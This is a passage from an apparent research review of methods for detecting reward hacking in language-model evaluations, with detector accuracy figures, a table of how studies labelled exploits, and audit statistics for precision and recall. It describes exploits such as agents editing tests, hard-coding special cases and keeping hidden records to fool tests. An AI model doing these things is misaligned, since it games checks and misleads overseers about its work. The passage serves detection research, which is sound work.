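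BenchShield collects evidence from the system that runs the evaluation, such as which files reached the scorer and where the reward came from. Language models then review the parts that need interpretation. In a test with 144 runs, BenchShield reached a verdict on 126, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. If the 18 runs without a verdict count as failures, its accuracy was 84%. It caught 50 of the 60 exploits and wrongly flagged 3 of the 84 runs without one.

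A language model that saw only the task, the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time, compared with 58% for calling every run honest. The detector was probably unreliable as well as lacking evidence. Zheng and colleagues also chose tasks that required evidence from the run itself, so transcripts may be more useful on other tasks.

### How each study decided what was an exploit

All these results depend on how the researchers labelled the samples. GRIFT and TRACE often used a counterfactual test, which changes the loophole and checks whether the model still succeeds. If a model answers correctly with a correct hint but fails with a wrong one, they label the original response an exploit.

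| Study | Where the exploits came from | How the researchers labelled them |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GRIFT | Planted hints in mathematics and code, guessing on logic puzzles | Wrong hints for mathematics and code, GPT-5 for logic |
| Wang and colleagues, TRACE | Planted hints and planted scoring flaws | Wrong hints, or scoring again without the flaw |
| Miao and colleagues, InfoRM | Training against a learned reward model | GPT-4, using a list of common exploits |
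| Zhong and colleagues, Hodoscope | Flaws in benchmarks and deliberately impossible tasks | Rules matching clear-cut exploiting actions |
| Belenky and colleagues, Terminal-Wrench encoder | Agents prompted to exploit the tests | Labels supplied with the dataset |
| Quan and colleagues, RH-Detect | Natural and prompted exploits from several sources | Labels inherited from those sources |
| Zheng and colleagues, BenchShield | Natural and prompted exploits in public runs | Human review, then replayed exploits for the 144-run test |

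Even a counterfactual test can mislabel samples. Suppose a model honestly solves a problem 70% of the time. If the test uses a fresh attempt, the model has a 30% chance of failing it, and the researchers would then label an honest solution an exploit. Checking samples against a list of known exploits can instead label an exploit as honest. GPT-4 checked for excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetitive text, so it could easily have missed an exploit of another kind.

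Planted loopholes are probably easier to separate because they tend to produce one consistent behaviour. Natural exploits can take several forms. On ImpossibleBench, Hodoscope showed separate clusters for editing tests, adding special cases and keeping hidden records to fool the tests. A two-cluster fit could group some of these exploits with honest work.

Prompting an agent to exploit may also change when it does so. In Terminal-Wrench's exploiting runs, 54% of the evidence the small network used came from the first fifth of the run, often when agents were inspecting the tests. In Zheng and colleagues' collection, which includes natural exploits, the typical first attempt came 60% of the way through the run. A detector trained on prompted exploits might therefore rely on early signs that natural exploits lack.

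### Checking a split with random audits

An analyst can check any of these methods on their own data by auditing a random selection of flagged samples. If 71 of 100 prove to be exploits, the estimated precision is 71%, with a standard error of √(0.71 × 0.29/100), or 4.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 62% to 80%. The selection must be random, unlike the 16 samples nearest each centre in GRIFT.

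Auditing flagged samples does not reveal how many exploits the method missed. In the running example, with d = 2 and a 5% exploiting share, the best rule flags about 2,230 of 100,000 samples, and about 1,580 of those are exploits (71% precision). To estimate recall, the analyst also needs to audit unflagged samples.

| Unflagged samples audited | Exploits found | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
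|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 35% | 16% to 72% |
| 1,000 | 35 | 32% | 25% to 40% |

These intervals treat the number of flagged exploits as known. Even so, the first is too wide to show whether the rule finds most exploits or very few. Finding no exploits in 100 unflagged samples would not show this either, because up to about 3% of all unflagged samples, or nearly 3,000, could still be exploits.

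Audits can also test the membership probabilities. In the running example, about 31% of the samples with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.5 should be exploits. If a random audit of 100 such samples found only 10 exploits, the fitted split would be wrong, even if the mixture matched the reward distribution perfectly.
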